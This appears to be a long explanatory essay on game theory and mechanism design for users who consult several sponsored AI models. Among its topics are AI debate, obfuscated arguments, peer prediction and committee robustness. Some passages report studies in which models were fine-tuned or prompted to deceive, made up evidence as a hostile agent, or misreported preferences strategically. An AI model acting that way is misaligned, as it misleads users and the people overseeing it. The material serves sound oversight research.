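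They then require the user to react smoothly to small contradictions, so that when reports nearly agree, she chooses something close to both. Under this requirement, full revelation fails for biases of any size in two-dimensional problems whose limits form a smooth curve, unless the biases point in the same direction. The members can still convey some information, however large their biases, unless these point in exactly opposite directions. Doses and lengths of treatment both have limits, so the doctor should expect useful but imperfect answers to her two questions.

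### Claims the user can check

All of this assumes that a member can say anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, in which a sender may withhold information but cannot lie. A model is in roughly this position when it must support its claims with quotations the user can look up, code she can run or calculations she can repeat.

If the user is suspicious enough, she may need only one model, even if it has a stake in her decision. Suppose a drug's success rate is equally likely to be 40, 60 or 80 per cent, and the manufacturer's model can either show her the trial report or stay silent. If silence left her estimate at the average of 60, the model would show her the report whenever the rate was 80. Silence would then mean 40 or 60, an average of 50, so the model would also show her the report when the rate was 60. It would stay silent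 only when the rate was 40, so she can infer that rate from its silence.

This reasoning requires the doctor to know that the trial took place, know what the manufacturer wants, and treat silence as bad news. If she hears nothing and keeps her estimate at 60, she will think too well of the worst drug. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) shows that competition does not make up for such failings in general, but that it can reduce or even remove the need for a sophisticated and well-informed listener if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. If a rival company's model has the same trial report and gains whenever the doctor thinks less of the drug, it will show her a success rate of 40, which she only has to read.

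Suppose each of the two lawyers can prove the truth to the judge or keep silent, but cannot fake a proof. The defender can then secure an acquittal by proving that the defendant is innocent, or the prosecutor can secure a conviction by proving that the defendant is guilty, whichever is true. The judge therefore reaches the right verdict every time, even without knowing either lawyer's rule.

| What the lawyers can do | Judge's utility in every equilibrium |
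|---|---|
| Commit to a rule in advance | 2 |
| Say anything | 5/3 |
| Withhold evidence, but not fake it | 2 |

For a user who cannot rely on commitment, checkable claims are therefore the best substitute among the cases considered here. But they don't protect her from omissions when the members' interests coincide. If every drug of a certain class causes the same side effect, and each company on the committee sells one, no member gains by showing a doctor the evidence. Everything they quote will be true, and a doctor who doesn't know the evidence exists won't notice that it is missing.

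### Debate between two models

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed a committee of two AI systems with exactly opposed rewards. The systems take turns arguing about a question, a human judge names the winner, and each system is rewarded only for winning. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

Opposed rewards alone cannot achieve this. If the judge can check nothing, each debater wants to win whether its side is right or wrong, so, as with the two lawyers, a side's chance of winning is the same either way. The judge must be able to verify something for a debate to be informative, but the advantage of debate is that she may have to verify very little. Suppose a treatment plan rests on 1,024 claims, one of which is false. The honest debater says which half of the list contains the false claim, then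 which half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds one claim is left, and the judge checks only that.

Collina and colleagues point out that a debater wants the judge to declare it the winner, while a member of their committee wants to influence what the user does, and the user may have many actions to choose from. For a patient of type C, the maker of drug 1 wants the doctor to prescribe drug 1. If the doctor assigned that company's model to argue for drug 3, the model would do best by arguing badly and losing. A researcher who trains two debaters can reward them only for winning, but a user who subscribes to models from several companies doesn't set their rewards.

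Members of a committee may also share some aims, unlike two exact opponents in a contest. If every sponsor stands to gain from a prescription, two sponsored models can argue fiercely about which drug is better without either suggesting that the patient needs no drug.

### Obfuscated arguments

The search through 1,024 claims worked because the honest debater knew where the error was. A dishonest debater can try to prevent this with an obfuscated argument, one so intricate that nobody can find the flaw. Suppose a false conclusion rests on 100 steps, each of which looks 99 per cent likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the probability that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so the argument is more likely than not to fail somewhere. But the honest debater cannot say which step is wrong, and a judge who checks one at random will probably find nothing wrong with it.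 Finding the flaw may take more computation than anybody has, even though the dishonest debater's strategy takes little.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras responded in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) by giving the debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its claim down into smaller ones. The estimator assigns each a probability of being true, without having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong and say whether the figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example, the estimator could give each step 99 per cent and the conclusion 37 per cent. If the prover does not know where the flaw is either, it cannot show that any of these figures is wrong, so an obscure argument no longer helps it.

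Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main assumption is stability, meaning that an argument's conclusion does not depend on very small changes in the probabilities of its parts. The 100-step argument is not stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99 to 99.5 per cent raises that of the conclusion from 37 to 61 per cent, and few estimators could tell 99 from 99.5. The guarantee therefore covers questions that have a stable argument for the right answer, and it is not known how many difficult questions have one.

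### Experiments with judges

The best-known experiments date from 2024 and used models that providers have since replaced. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. Language-model judges chose the right answer 76 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 48 per cent without help, and human judges did so 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. The judges could also see which of the debaters' quotations appeared in the story, so the setting was closer to verifiable disclosure than to cheap talk.

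*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. It compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. When the researchers assigned the consultant's answer at random, debate led to more accurate judgements on every task. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is a fairer test for a user. Debate did better than the judge alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed when the debaters and the judge had the same information.

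Human judges may also start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied how such judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and found that debate improved accuracy by 4 to 10 per cent compared with consulting a single adviser.

None of the models in these studies had a sponsor with a stake in the judge's decision. The results are evidence that opposing arguments help a judge who knows less than the debaters. The studies did not test a committee whose members would all prefer to leave the same passage unquoted.

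## Can the combining rule make honest reports pay?

So far, the doctor has listened to the members and then done whatever seemed best. She could instead announce in advance a rule that turns their reports into a decision or a reward, and choose the rule so that members don't benefit from lying. Economists call this mechanism design. A rule is strategy-proof if no member can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. As with quantal response, the doctor has to commit to the rule.

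### Averages and medians

Suppose three models each recommend a dose to a doctor, who prescribes the average. The company behind each model wants the prescribed dose to be as close as possible to its own ideal, and the ideals are 40, 50 and 60 milligrams. If the models report these ideals honestly, the doctor prescribes 50. The third company can get 60 instead by having its model report 90, because (40 + 50 + 90)/3 = 60.

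The others can exaggerate too. If reports must lie between 0 and 100, the equilibrium reports are 0, 50 and 100. Their average is 50 again, but only because the ideals are symmetrical. With ideals of 20, 30 and 40, the honest average is 30. The equilibrium reports are then 0, 0 and 100, which give a dose of 33.

Taking the median removes the reason to exaggerate. If three models report 40, 50 and 60, the median is 50, and it stays at 50 if the third model reports 90 instead. The third model can change the result only by reporting less than 50, which lowers the dose and leaves its company worse off. Similarly, the first model can only raise the dose, which leaves its own company worse off. The second model has no reason to misreport, because the median already equals its honest report.

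This argument holds only if each company prefers doses nearer its ideal, which economists call single-peaked preferences. Suppose a company sells only 40 and 80 milligram tablets, so it likes 80 best, 40 second best and 60 least. If the other two models report 30 and 60, an honest report of 80 makes the median 60. A false report of 40 makes the median 40, which the company prefers. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, finds that Soviet control theorists and Western economists developed corresponding families of median rules, at first without citing each other.

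An honest report here states what the company wants, which may differ from what is best for the patient. If the best dose is 50 and the three ideal doses are 10, 20 and 30 too high, the doctor will hear 60, 70 and 80 and prescribe the median, 70. The median is also less accurate than the average if the members turn out to be cooperative. For three reports with independent, normally distributed errors, the variance of its error is about 35 per cent higher.

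### Votes over three or more options

Drugs, unlike doses, have no natural order, so the doctor cannot take a median of them. She could hold a vote, but a voter may gain by misreporting. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that pick one winner from three or more options without using chance, where every option can win and voters may hold any ranking. Unless such a rule always picks one particular voter's top choice, a voter can do better by misreporting under some combination of preferences.

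One of their examples has three voters and three options, which could be the doctor's drugs. The first voter ranks the drugs 1, 2, 3, the second ranks them 2, 3, 1, and the third ranks them 3, 2, 1. The drug with the most first places wins, and drug 1 wins ties. If everybody votes honestly, all three drugs tie and drug 1 wins, which is the third voter's worst result. If the third voter puts drug 2 first instead, drug 2 wins by two votes to one.

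With only two options, a majority vote is strategy-proof. But if the doctor uses a series of two-way votes to choose among three drugs, the theorem applies to the series as a whole. She can get around the theorem by using chance, for instance by following one member picked at random. A member's report then matters only when she follows it, so no member has a reason to lie. With the three drug sponsors, whose bonus is 0.3, this rule gives the doctor 0.64 on average, compared with 0.53 without advice and 0.70 from an aligned model. She gets 0.06 less than with an aligned model because she learns which drug each sponsor wants, not the patient's type.

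### Do language models exploit such rules?

The theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate exist, but a model still has to find them. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues built a benchmark of 600 small elections to test whether models can. Each election has five voters, one of them a language model, and three, four or five options. The researchers checked every ballot the model could cast. In half of the elections, at least one ballot gets the model a better winner than its honest ballot does, and in the other half none does.

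The prompt gives the model its true ranking, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the order for breaking ties. One version tells the model to vote sincerely, and another tells it to get the best winner it can. A third reminds it that honest voting matters, and a fourth asks it to act as an expert in voting theory. This design lets researchers distinguish a model that never tries to manipulate from one that tries and miscalculates.

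A full run with four models would produce 9,600 ballots, but the paper reports no results from language models, so how often they try to manipulate these votes and how often they succeed are still unknown. The researchers found no peer-reviewed study that had measured either rate for this task. They do report how often a ballot chosen at random would improve the result in the elections where manipulation is possible.

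| Voting rule | How an option wins | Random ballots that help |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Most first places | 26.9% |
| Borda | Most points, with more for higher places | 12.8% |
| Approval | On the most voters' lists of acceptable options | 18.7% |
| Instant runoff | Survives as the option with the fewest first places drops out each round | 29.9% |
| Copeland | Best record in head-to-head contests | 21.7% |

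These figures don't predict which rules a model would exploit. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite experiments in which small neural networks learned to manipulate votes with limited information. Borda was comparatively easy for the networks to manipulate and instant runoff was comparatively hard, the reverse of the order for random ballots.

Models do misreport in a related task. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, gave GPT and Gemini agents preferences over possible partners and asked them to submit rankings, which a central rule used to pair them up. The agents often misreported under the Boston rule, where an agent that ranks a popular partner first and misses out may lose its second choice as well, and so can benefit from lying. Truth-telling rates were mostly close to 100 per cent under deferred acceptance and random serial dictatorship,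 two rules under which the agents submitting rankings do best by being honest.

But Gemini's truth-telling rates centred between 70 and 90 per cent under a third rule, top trading cycles, which is also strategy-proof. Agents were less truthful when the task described a labour market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the problem was the same. Models can therefore misjudge a rule and lie when lying gains them nothing, so a user who adopts a strategy-proof rule should still test whether her committee's members report honestly under it.

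### Paying for accurate forecasts

The doctor would usually rather know what the members believe than what they want. If she later learns the truth, she can reward them for accuracy. Suppose she asks for the probability that a treatment will work. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the treatment works and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If a member believes the probability is 0.7 and reports *p*, its expected score is

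0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*² = 0.21 + (*p* − 0.7)².

The expected score is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.9, and 0.30 for a report of 1, and lower scores are better. This scoring rule is proper, which means that no report has a better expected score than the honest one.

Other natural measures of accuracy fail this test. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) considers the absolute difference between forecast and outcome. If a member believes the probability is 0.49 and reports *p*, its expected loss is 0.49 + 0.02*p*, so it does best to report 0. In the paper's example, a second member is certain that the event will happen. The two beliefs together clearly favour the event, but the user sees one report of 0 and one of 1.

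Forecasters may also misreport for reasons unrelated to the score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention weather forecasters who report a 5 per cent chance of rain as 25 per cent, because the public dislikes unexpected rain.

### When a member also cares about the decision

A drug company has a stronger reason to shade its forecasts. Suppose the doctor pays for accuracy at a rate of *S* dollars per unit of Brier score, and a member that exaggerates its drug's chance of success by *d* gains *g·d* dollars in expected sales. From the formula above, the exaggeration costs it *S·d*² in expected payments. Its net gain, *g·d* − *S·d*², is largest when

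*d* = *g*/(2*S*).

Suppose the company earns $30 from each prescription, and each percentage point added to the forecast makes the doctor one percentage point more likely to prescribe. Then *g* is $30. If *S* is $100, the model exaggerates by 0.15, so it reports a belief of 0.60 as 0.75. If *S* is $1,000, it exaggerates by 0.015. Raising *S* shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it, because a very small exaggeration barely reduces accuracy.

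If the doctor knows *g*, she can remove the distortion by subtracting *g*/(2*S*) from the report before acting on it, while still scoring the original report. Under cheap talk, the model exaggerated more when she tried to correct for a known bias. Here it has no incentive to, because her correction doesn't change how much an extra point in the report brings in sales or costs in payments.

The formula assumes that sales rise gradually with the forecast. If the doctor prescribes the drug only when the forecast reaches 0.5, the company gains either $30 or nothing, and it will exaggerate to reach 0.5 as long as *S·d*² is less than $30. With *S* at $1,000, its model will report 0.5 for any belief between about 0.33 and 0.5. Raising *S* tenfold reduces the largest exaggeration only from 0.17 to 0.055. The gain would be gradual again if the doctor followed quantal response, choosing better actions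 more often but not always.

Her decisions also determine which forecasts she can check. If the maker of drug 1 tells her that drug 3 rarely works, she will not prescribe drug 3, so she will not find out whether the claim was true. She could give each drug to a few randomly chosen patients and increase the payment in those cases to make up for their rarity, but doctors have good reasons not to experiment on patients this way.

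### Weights that follow accuracy

Most users can't pay a provider for each forecast, but they can decide whose advice to follow. They can give each member a weight and, after every case, raise the weights of the accurate members and lower the rest. A common measure of such a rule is regret, the user's total loss minus the total loss of the single member that proves best in hindsight.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers study members that want as much weight as possible. If members are honest, the standard weighted majority rule has, in the long run, at most twice the loss of the best member. That ratio can be at least four when members are selfish and the user measures absolute loss. A strategy-proof version of the rule guarantees a ratio of at most 2 + √2, or about 3.4, and a randomised one guarantees at most 2.62. But Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that no natural rule brings regret per case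 to zero with selfish members and absolute loss. The Brier score avoids this problem in their model because it makes honesty optimal under the standard rule.

In *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue that members should care about their share of the total weight, since doubling everybody's weight changes nobody's influence. If members do care about their shares, the standard rule no longer makes honesty their best strategy, even with the Brier score. Suppose one of three equally weighted members thinks a treatment has an even chance of working, and the other two report that it cannot work. If it does work, the other two lose weight, so each unit of the first member's weight becomes a larger share of the total. The first member therefore has more to gain from a good score in that case. If the rule multiplies each weight by 1 minus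 half the member's loss, the first member's best report is about 0.53 instead of 0.5, though this raises its expected share only from 38.55 to 38.57 per cent.

Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive by updating the shares directly:

new share = old share × [1 − *η*(own loss − average loss)].

Here *η* sets how fast the shares change, and the average weights each member's loss by its share. If three members with equal shares forecast 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the event happens, their losses are 0.04, 0.25 and 0.49, with an average of 0.26. With *η* at 0.1, their shares become 34.1, 33.4 and 32.6 per cent. A member's expected share now falls linearly as its expected loss rises, so it does best by reporting honestly, which minimises that loss. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) also restricts updates to those that are linear in the loss.

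With *K* members and *T* cases, the regret is at most 2√(*T* ln *K*). For three members, this bound is 0.066 per case over 1,000 cases and 0.021 per case over 10,000. In tests on data from a FiveThirtyEight forecasting contest, the rule's regret was almost the same as the standard method's. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) extends the approach to a user who selects several members for each case.

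The proof covers only members that care about their share in the next round, as *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) also notes. *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) gives the first rule that both makes honesty strictly best for members that plan further ahead and has regret per case that shrinks toward zero.

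Their rule chooses a member by lottery. For every past case, the user draws one member at random and gives it a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its loss in that case. She then follows the member with the fewest points, and redraws all the points before the next case. An honest forecast minimises a member's expected loss and hence its chance of a point. The proof assumes that each member regards the cases as independent. This assumption would fail if, for example, the members' forecasts about many patients all relied on one trial that might be wrong.

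All these results assume that influence is a member's only goal, but a sponsor wants influence in order to use it. With three members and 1,000 cases, Freeman and colleagues' formula sets *η* at about 0.033, so a member loses at most 3.3 per cent of its share for one false report. A drug company could forecast honestly for years and then lie in the case that matters most to it, such as whether a hospital should adopt its drug.

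### Questions with no checkable answer

When the doctor never learns the truth, peer prediction can still score a member's report by how well it predicts another member's report. Miller and colleagues introduced this method in 2005.

Suppose two models read a scan that is equally likely to show disease or not, and each reads it correctly 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other. If one sees disease, the probability that the other does too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The doctor uses each model's report to forecast the probability that the other will report disease, which is 0.68 after a report of disease and 0.32 after a report of none, and scores the forecast with the Brier score. If the second model is honest and the first sees disease, the first has an expected loss of 0.22 if it reports what it saw and 0.35 if it lies.

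But both models could also report disease every time without looking at the scan. Each would then lose only (1 − 0.68)², or 0.10, and neither could gain by changing its report. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) identifies this weakness in the original method, where uninformative equilibria can score at least as well as honest reporting. It also notes that the method requires a statistical link between what the two models see.

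Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a score that deals with constant answers. A separate model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant's score is

log P(other's answer | own answer) − log P(other's answer).

In the scan example, honest reports receive an average reward of 0.066, using natural logarithms. If both models always report disease and the expert has learned to expect this, it learns nothing new from the reports and the reward is zero. Qiu and colleagues state that if all the models share the same prior, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward, though another may give an equal one. For example, if both models consistently said "healthy" when they saw disease and vice versa, and the expert had learned this, each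 report would be as informative about the other as under honest reporting.

The researchers also trained models with this score. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers. Then, without using the correct answers, they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores to those with low ones. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

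In a separate test, the researchers prompted some models to deceive and measured how well the scores identified them. An ordinary model judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when they were more than 100 times the expert's size. However, a model that lies about everything is easier to catch than one that lies only about its sponsor's drug. The main theorems also do not cover collusion.

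Another weakness of peer prediction is that it rewards a member for repeating a mistake the others share, because the member's answer then helps predict theirs. This matters for committees of language models, whose errors are often alike. The method in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) carries a similar risk, because it rewards several judge models for agreeing with each other and then trains another model to match their majority.

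Rules designed for strategic members can also be a poor choice for cooperative ones. Under the surprisingly popular rule, each member gives its answer and predicts the others' answers, and the winner is the answer that turns out to be more common than predicted. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) argues that this rule is unsuitable for combining language models that have no incentive to give wrong answers.

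### Charging for influence over the answer

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers rules that only pick a winner. If the members can also make payments, the user can set the payments so that lying costs a member more than it gains. Novikov dates the classic mechanisms of this kind, by Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, to the period from 1961 to 1973.

Suppose the operator of a medical chatbot lets the three sponsors bid on which drug to recommend for a patient of type C. Each sponsor reports what each drug is worth to it, and the operator recommends the drug with the highest total. Each sponsor then pays the total value the others lose because it took part. The table leaves out drug 2, which is far behind.

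| | Drug 1 | Drug 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Member 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Member 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Total | 2.1 | 2.4 |

Drug 3 wins. Without member 3, drug 1 would have won by 1.5 to 1.4, so member 3's report reduces the others' total value by 0.1, and member 3 pays that amount. Member 1 could make drug 1 win by overstating how much it values that drug. But members 2 and 3 together value drug 3 at 1.7 and drug 1 at only 1.2, so member 1 would pay 0.5 to gain 0.2 and does better to report honestly.

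The doctor gets the best drug here because the sponsors' utilities satisfy the convex hull condition with equal weights, so the sum of those utilities ranks the drugs as she does. Payments make the bids honest, but the auction still picks the outcome with the highest total value to the bidders. If two prosecutors bid for a verdict, both would honestly report that they prefer a conviction, and the auction would choose it.

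The operator cannot list every possible answer in free text, so a token auction chooses the text one token at a time. Each advertiser supplies a bid and a model that gives probabilities for the next token. A higher bid moves the combined probabilities closer to that advertiser's model. Suitable payments can make advertisers bid honestly, but do not by themselves make them report honest probabilities. If the operator averages the probabilities, an advertiser may exaggerate its own, just as the third company exaggerated its dose.

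Truthful aggregation for advertising deals with whole answers. The operator's own model writes several candidates, and each advertiser reports how much every candidate is worth to it. The operator then draws one candidate, with probabilities proportional to exp(total value/*β*), as in the pooling formula for cooperative models. If each advertiser pays for the loss its presence causes the others, including the formula's penalty for moving away from the operator's model, reporting honestly is again its best choice. The penalty is the user's only protection unless the advertisers' combined interests happen to match hers.

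### Would a provider's training respond?

A combining rule can influence a provider only if the provider cares about the rule's rewards and the user can observe what she needs to apply it.

| Rule | What the user must observe | What she must be able to reward | When a provider would train for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Only the reports | Nothing beyond the decision itself | The final figure affects its income |
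| Brier payments | The outcome of each forecast | Accuracy, with money or business | The payments outweigh the gain from a slanted forecast |
| Accuracy-based weights | Outcomes in many similar cases | Accuracy, with influence over later cases | It earns more when users follow its model |
| Peer prediction | Several members' answers to the same question | Informative answers, with money, business or a training signal | The score affects its income, or it trains on the score directly |
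| Payments for influence | Each sponsor's reported values | Nothing, but she or the operator must be able to charge | It keeps the sales and pays the charges |

One doctor pays too little to make a provider retrain a model. A hospital group, or a company that sells access to several models, could apply the same rule for all its users and offer a larger reward. It could also see the outcomes of far more cases.

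A model can respond to a rule without retraining if the prompt describes the rule, as the agents in Hoshino and colleagues' experiments did. But the prompt had also given those agents their preferences. A commercial model that favours its provider may do so because of how the provider trained it, and telling the model that the doctor rewards accuracy would not change the provider's incentives. A user of a commercial model also cannot train it on a score, as Qiu and colleagues did with theirs, because the user does not control the training.

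## Can an extra member, a hostile member or a coalition hurt the user?

A committee usually changes after the user tests it. A new provider may join, someone may tamper with an honest model, or two of the companies may start working together.

### An extra member

The convex hull condition requires only that some set of non-negative weights works. If the old members' weights met the condition, they still do when a newcomer is given a weight of zero. So adding a member can lower *ε* but cannot raise it. If the doctor adds a fourth model whose sponsor cares only about sales of drug 1, she is still guaranteed 0.70.

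The proof also holds for even worse newcomers, because a member with zero weight drops out of the weighted sum. Such a member could answer at random or try to do harm, as long as the user knows its rule and the members with positive weights are still in equilibrium.

When *ε* is above zero, however, the user may have been getting more than the guarantee, and a newcomer might take some of that away. In the selection game, a newcomer can rule out bad outcomes but can't create them, so the user's worst equilibrium can't get worse, at least if no member randomises between rules. When Collina and colleagues listed equilibria, they used the fact that an equilibrium survives if every member copies the rule of the one the user chose. Take any equilibrium of the larger committee, let every member copy the chosen rule, and remove the newcomer. The remaining members have no new way to gain, so the smaller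 committee could already have produced the same outcome.

If the user consults every member, it is less certain that an extra member does no harm. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) shows that more competition tends to increase the information revealed, whatever the senders want. *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders* (Li and Norman, 2018) traces this result to three assumptions: the senders' messages can be correlated in any way, the senders move simultaneously, and none of them randomises between strategies. It gives examples showing that if any one of these assumptions fails, adding a sender can reduce the information revealed.

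An invented example shows how the order of moves can do this. A doctor's patients are equally likely to be type A or type B. She can give them a general drug, a drug targeted at one type, or surgery for one type.

| Treatment | Benefit if she has the type right | Benefit if she has it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General drug | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Targeted drug | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Surgery | 1.00 | 0 |

She prefers the general drug until she is 60 per cent sure of the type, then the targeted drug until she is 75 per cent sure, and surgery above that. In a tie she picks the milder treatment. Company 1 earns 1 from each targeted drug, 0.5 from each general drug and nothing from surgery. Company 2 earns money only from the general drug.

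If company 1's model is her only adviser, it can name the right type 75 per cent of the time. She then always uses the targeted drug, which is the best result for the company, and her patients get 0.75 on average instead of 0.66. (Slightly vaguer answers would earn the company just as much, so suppose it picks the most helpful rule among equals.)

Now suppose the doctor shows each of these answers to company 2's model and asks for comments, and company 2 sets its rule after seeing company 1's. Of every 200 patients labelled type A, 150 are type A. Company 2's model confirms the label for 75 of these and gives no comment on the other 125 patients, 60 per cent of whom are type A. The doctor operates on the 75 and gives the rest the general drug. Company 1 earns about 0.31 per patient, but it would earn 0.5 if its model gave no labels and every patient got the general drug. Company 1 therefore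 has its model give no labels, company 2 has no reason to add anything, and the patients are back at 0.66.

Under Gentzkow and Kamenica's three assumptions, the same two companies would reveal every patient's type, because whenever the doctor was still unsure, one of them could gain by telling her more. Li and Norman (2021), in *Sequential persuasion*, find that adding a sender who moves first cannot make the equilibrium less informative, but in this example the newcomer moved second.

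Gentzkow and Kamenica allow any aims, so their result depends heavily on how the senders can move and combine their signals. Unlike the results above, the convex hull theorem assumes that some weighted average of the members' utilities is close to the user's. The example fails this condition because neither company's income depends on the patient's type. If the weighted average matches the user's utility exactly and every member can reveal the user's best action, each member can secure its full-disclosure payoff alone, whether the members move together or in turn and whether or not they randomise. The weighted sum of these payoffs then gives the user her first-best utility, so an extra member does not hurt her.

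### A hostile member

A user who knows a hostile member's rule can ignore that member's answers. She loses this protection if she hands all the answers to an aggregator that treats each one as an honest attempt.

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) measured how much one deceptive model harms a mixture of agents. Three models answered a question, three more read those answers and wrote their own, and a seventh wrote the final answer. The researchers then instructed one of the first six to deceive.

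The study used two tests. AlpacaEval 2.0 contains 805 open-ended requests. Its score is the share of comparisons in which a judge model prefers the committee's answer to one from an older GPT-4, corrected for length. QuALITY has multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly stories. The final model could not see the passage and had to rely on the other models, each of which saw only part of it in the hardest version. On QuALITY, the deceptive model argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, and it could make up evidence.

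| | AlpacaEval 2.0 | QuALITY, with the passage divided |
|---|---|---|
| Final model alone | 38.1% | 37.9% |
| Committee of honest models | 49.2% | 92.8% |
| One deceptive model | 37.9% | 44.3% |
| The same, with Dropout & Vote | not applicable | 61% |
| The same, with Dropout & Cluster | 50.1% | 80% |
| The same, with Cluster & Filter | 50.2% | 82% |

One deceptive model out of seven removed the whole benefit of the committee on the first test and most of it on the second. The QuALITY figure is the worst case the researchers found. In another setup, every model except the last saw the whole passage, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the final answer. Accuracy there fell only from 97.4 to 87.8 per cent with a deceptive model of the same kind, and to 96.4 per cent with a model that argued for a wrong answer without attacking the right one.

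A hostile member can be much worse than a missing one. In the worst case, removing the deceptive model's answer raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, even though the committee also lost that model's part of the passage. A larger final model made the committee somewhat more robust on QuALITY but did not reduce the damage on AlpacaEval.

The defences in the table discard or outvote answers that differ from the majority. Cluster & Filter converts the three answers that reach the final model into vectors, sorts them into two groups by similarity, and discards the smaller group. Dropout & Cluster has the final model write an answer from each of the seven possible selections of one, two or three inputs. It then groups those seven answers, discards the smaller group, and has the final model write a new answer from the rest. Dropout & Vote instead takes a majority vote among the seven answers.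 Each input appears in four of the seven selections, so a deceptive model can influence most of the votes, which may be why Dropout & Vote recovered less.

Wolf and colleagues tested these defences against a single deceptive model. If two of the three models that report to the final one promoted the same falsehood, such a filter would tend to discard the honest answer. It could also discard a correct answer when the other two models had made the same mistake, which happens often, as earlier sections showed.

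The attack was also unusually blatant because it targeted every question. A sponsored model that was accurate about everything except its sponsor's drug would do less damage on average but be harder to detect. Its answer could also be worded much like the other models' answers and differ in only one fact, which a filter based on overall similarity might miss.

### A coalition

Even at an equilibrium, two members may gain by changing their rules together. But we can apply Collina and colleagues' first theorem to a coalition if we treat the coalition as a single member with its own utility function. We derive the following result from that theorem, and the paper does not state it.

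Return to the three drug makers, each with a bonus *b* on its own drug. Suppose makers 1 and 2 agree to share their gains equally. Each now gains *b*/2 from a prescription of either drug, so the coalition's utility is the patient's benefit plus *b*/2 for drugs 1 and 2. Give the coalition a weight of 2/3 and maker 3 a weight of 1/3. The average bonus is then

2/3 × *b*/2 = *b*/3 for drugs 1 and 2, and 1/3 × *b* = *b*/3 for drug 3.

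The bonuses cancel as before, the convex hull condition holds exactly, and the doctor gets 0.70 in every equilibrium.

Now suppose maker 1 controls both models and cares only about sales of its own drug. Drug 2 no longer has a sponsor. With equal weights on makers 1 and 3, the average bonus is *b*/2 for drugs 1 and 3 and zero for drug 2, and any other weights make the largest gap wider. The best constant splits this gap in half, so

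*ε* = *b*/4, and the guarantee falls by 2*ε* = *b*/2.

With *b* = 0.3, the guarantee drops from 0.70 to 0.55, as it did when one sponsor left the committee. With these figures, though, the doctor again gets 0.70 in every equilibrium.

Unequal sharing has an intermediate effect. If the coalition gains *sb* from drug 1 and (1 − *s*)*b* from drug 2, with *s* at least one half, the guarantee falls by (2*s* − 1)*b*/(1 + *s*). A three-to-one split lowers it by about 0.09.

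The harm therefore depends on whose interests the coalition serves. If the two lawyers in the earlier trial formed a firm that maximized the sum of their utilities, the firm would want exactly what the judge wants. If the prosecutor instead bribed the defender to follow his orders, the judge would effectively have only the prosecutor as an adviser. He would reveal nothing, leaving her with a utility of 5/3 instead of 2.

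If all three drug makers formed a cartel and shared its gains equally, the cartel would also rank the drugs as the doctor does. But each maker is biased towards prescribing some drug rather than none, and the cartel would keep that bias.

### When competition reveals at least as much as collusion

Some companies would tell the user more if they colluded. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies. Each drug has a 1/5 chance of being high quality for a given consumer, independently of the other drug. Half of the consumers always buy the drug with the higher expected quality. The other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to be high quality for them. Each company can either reveal how good its own drug is for every consumer or reveal nothing. Each company's share of all consumers is as follows.

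| | Rival reveals nothing | Rival reveals quality |
|---|---|---|
| Company reveals nothing | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Company reveals quality | 1/5 | 17/50 |

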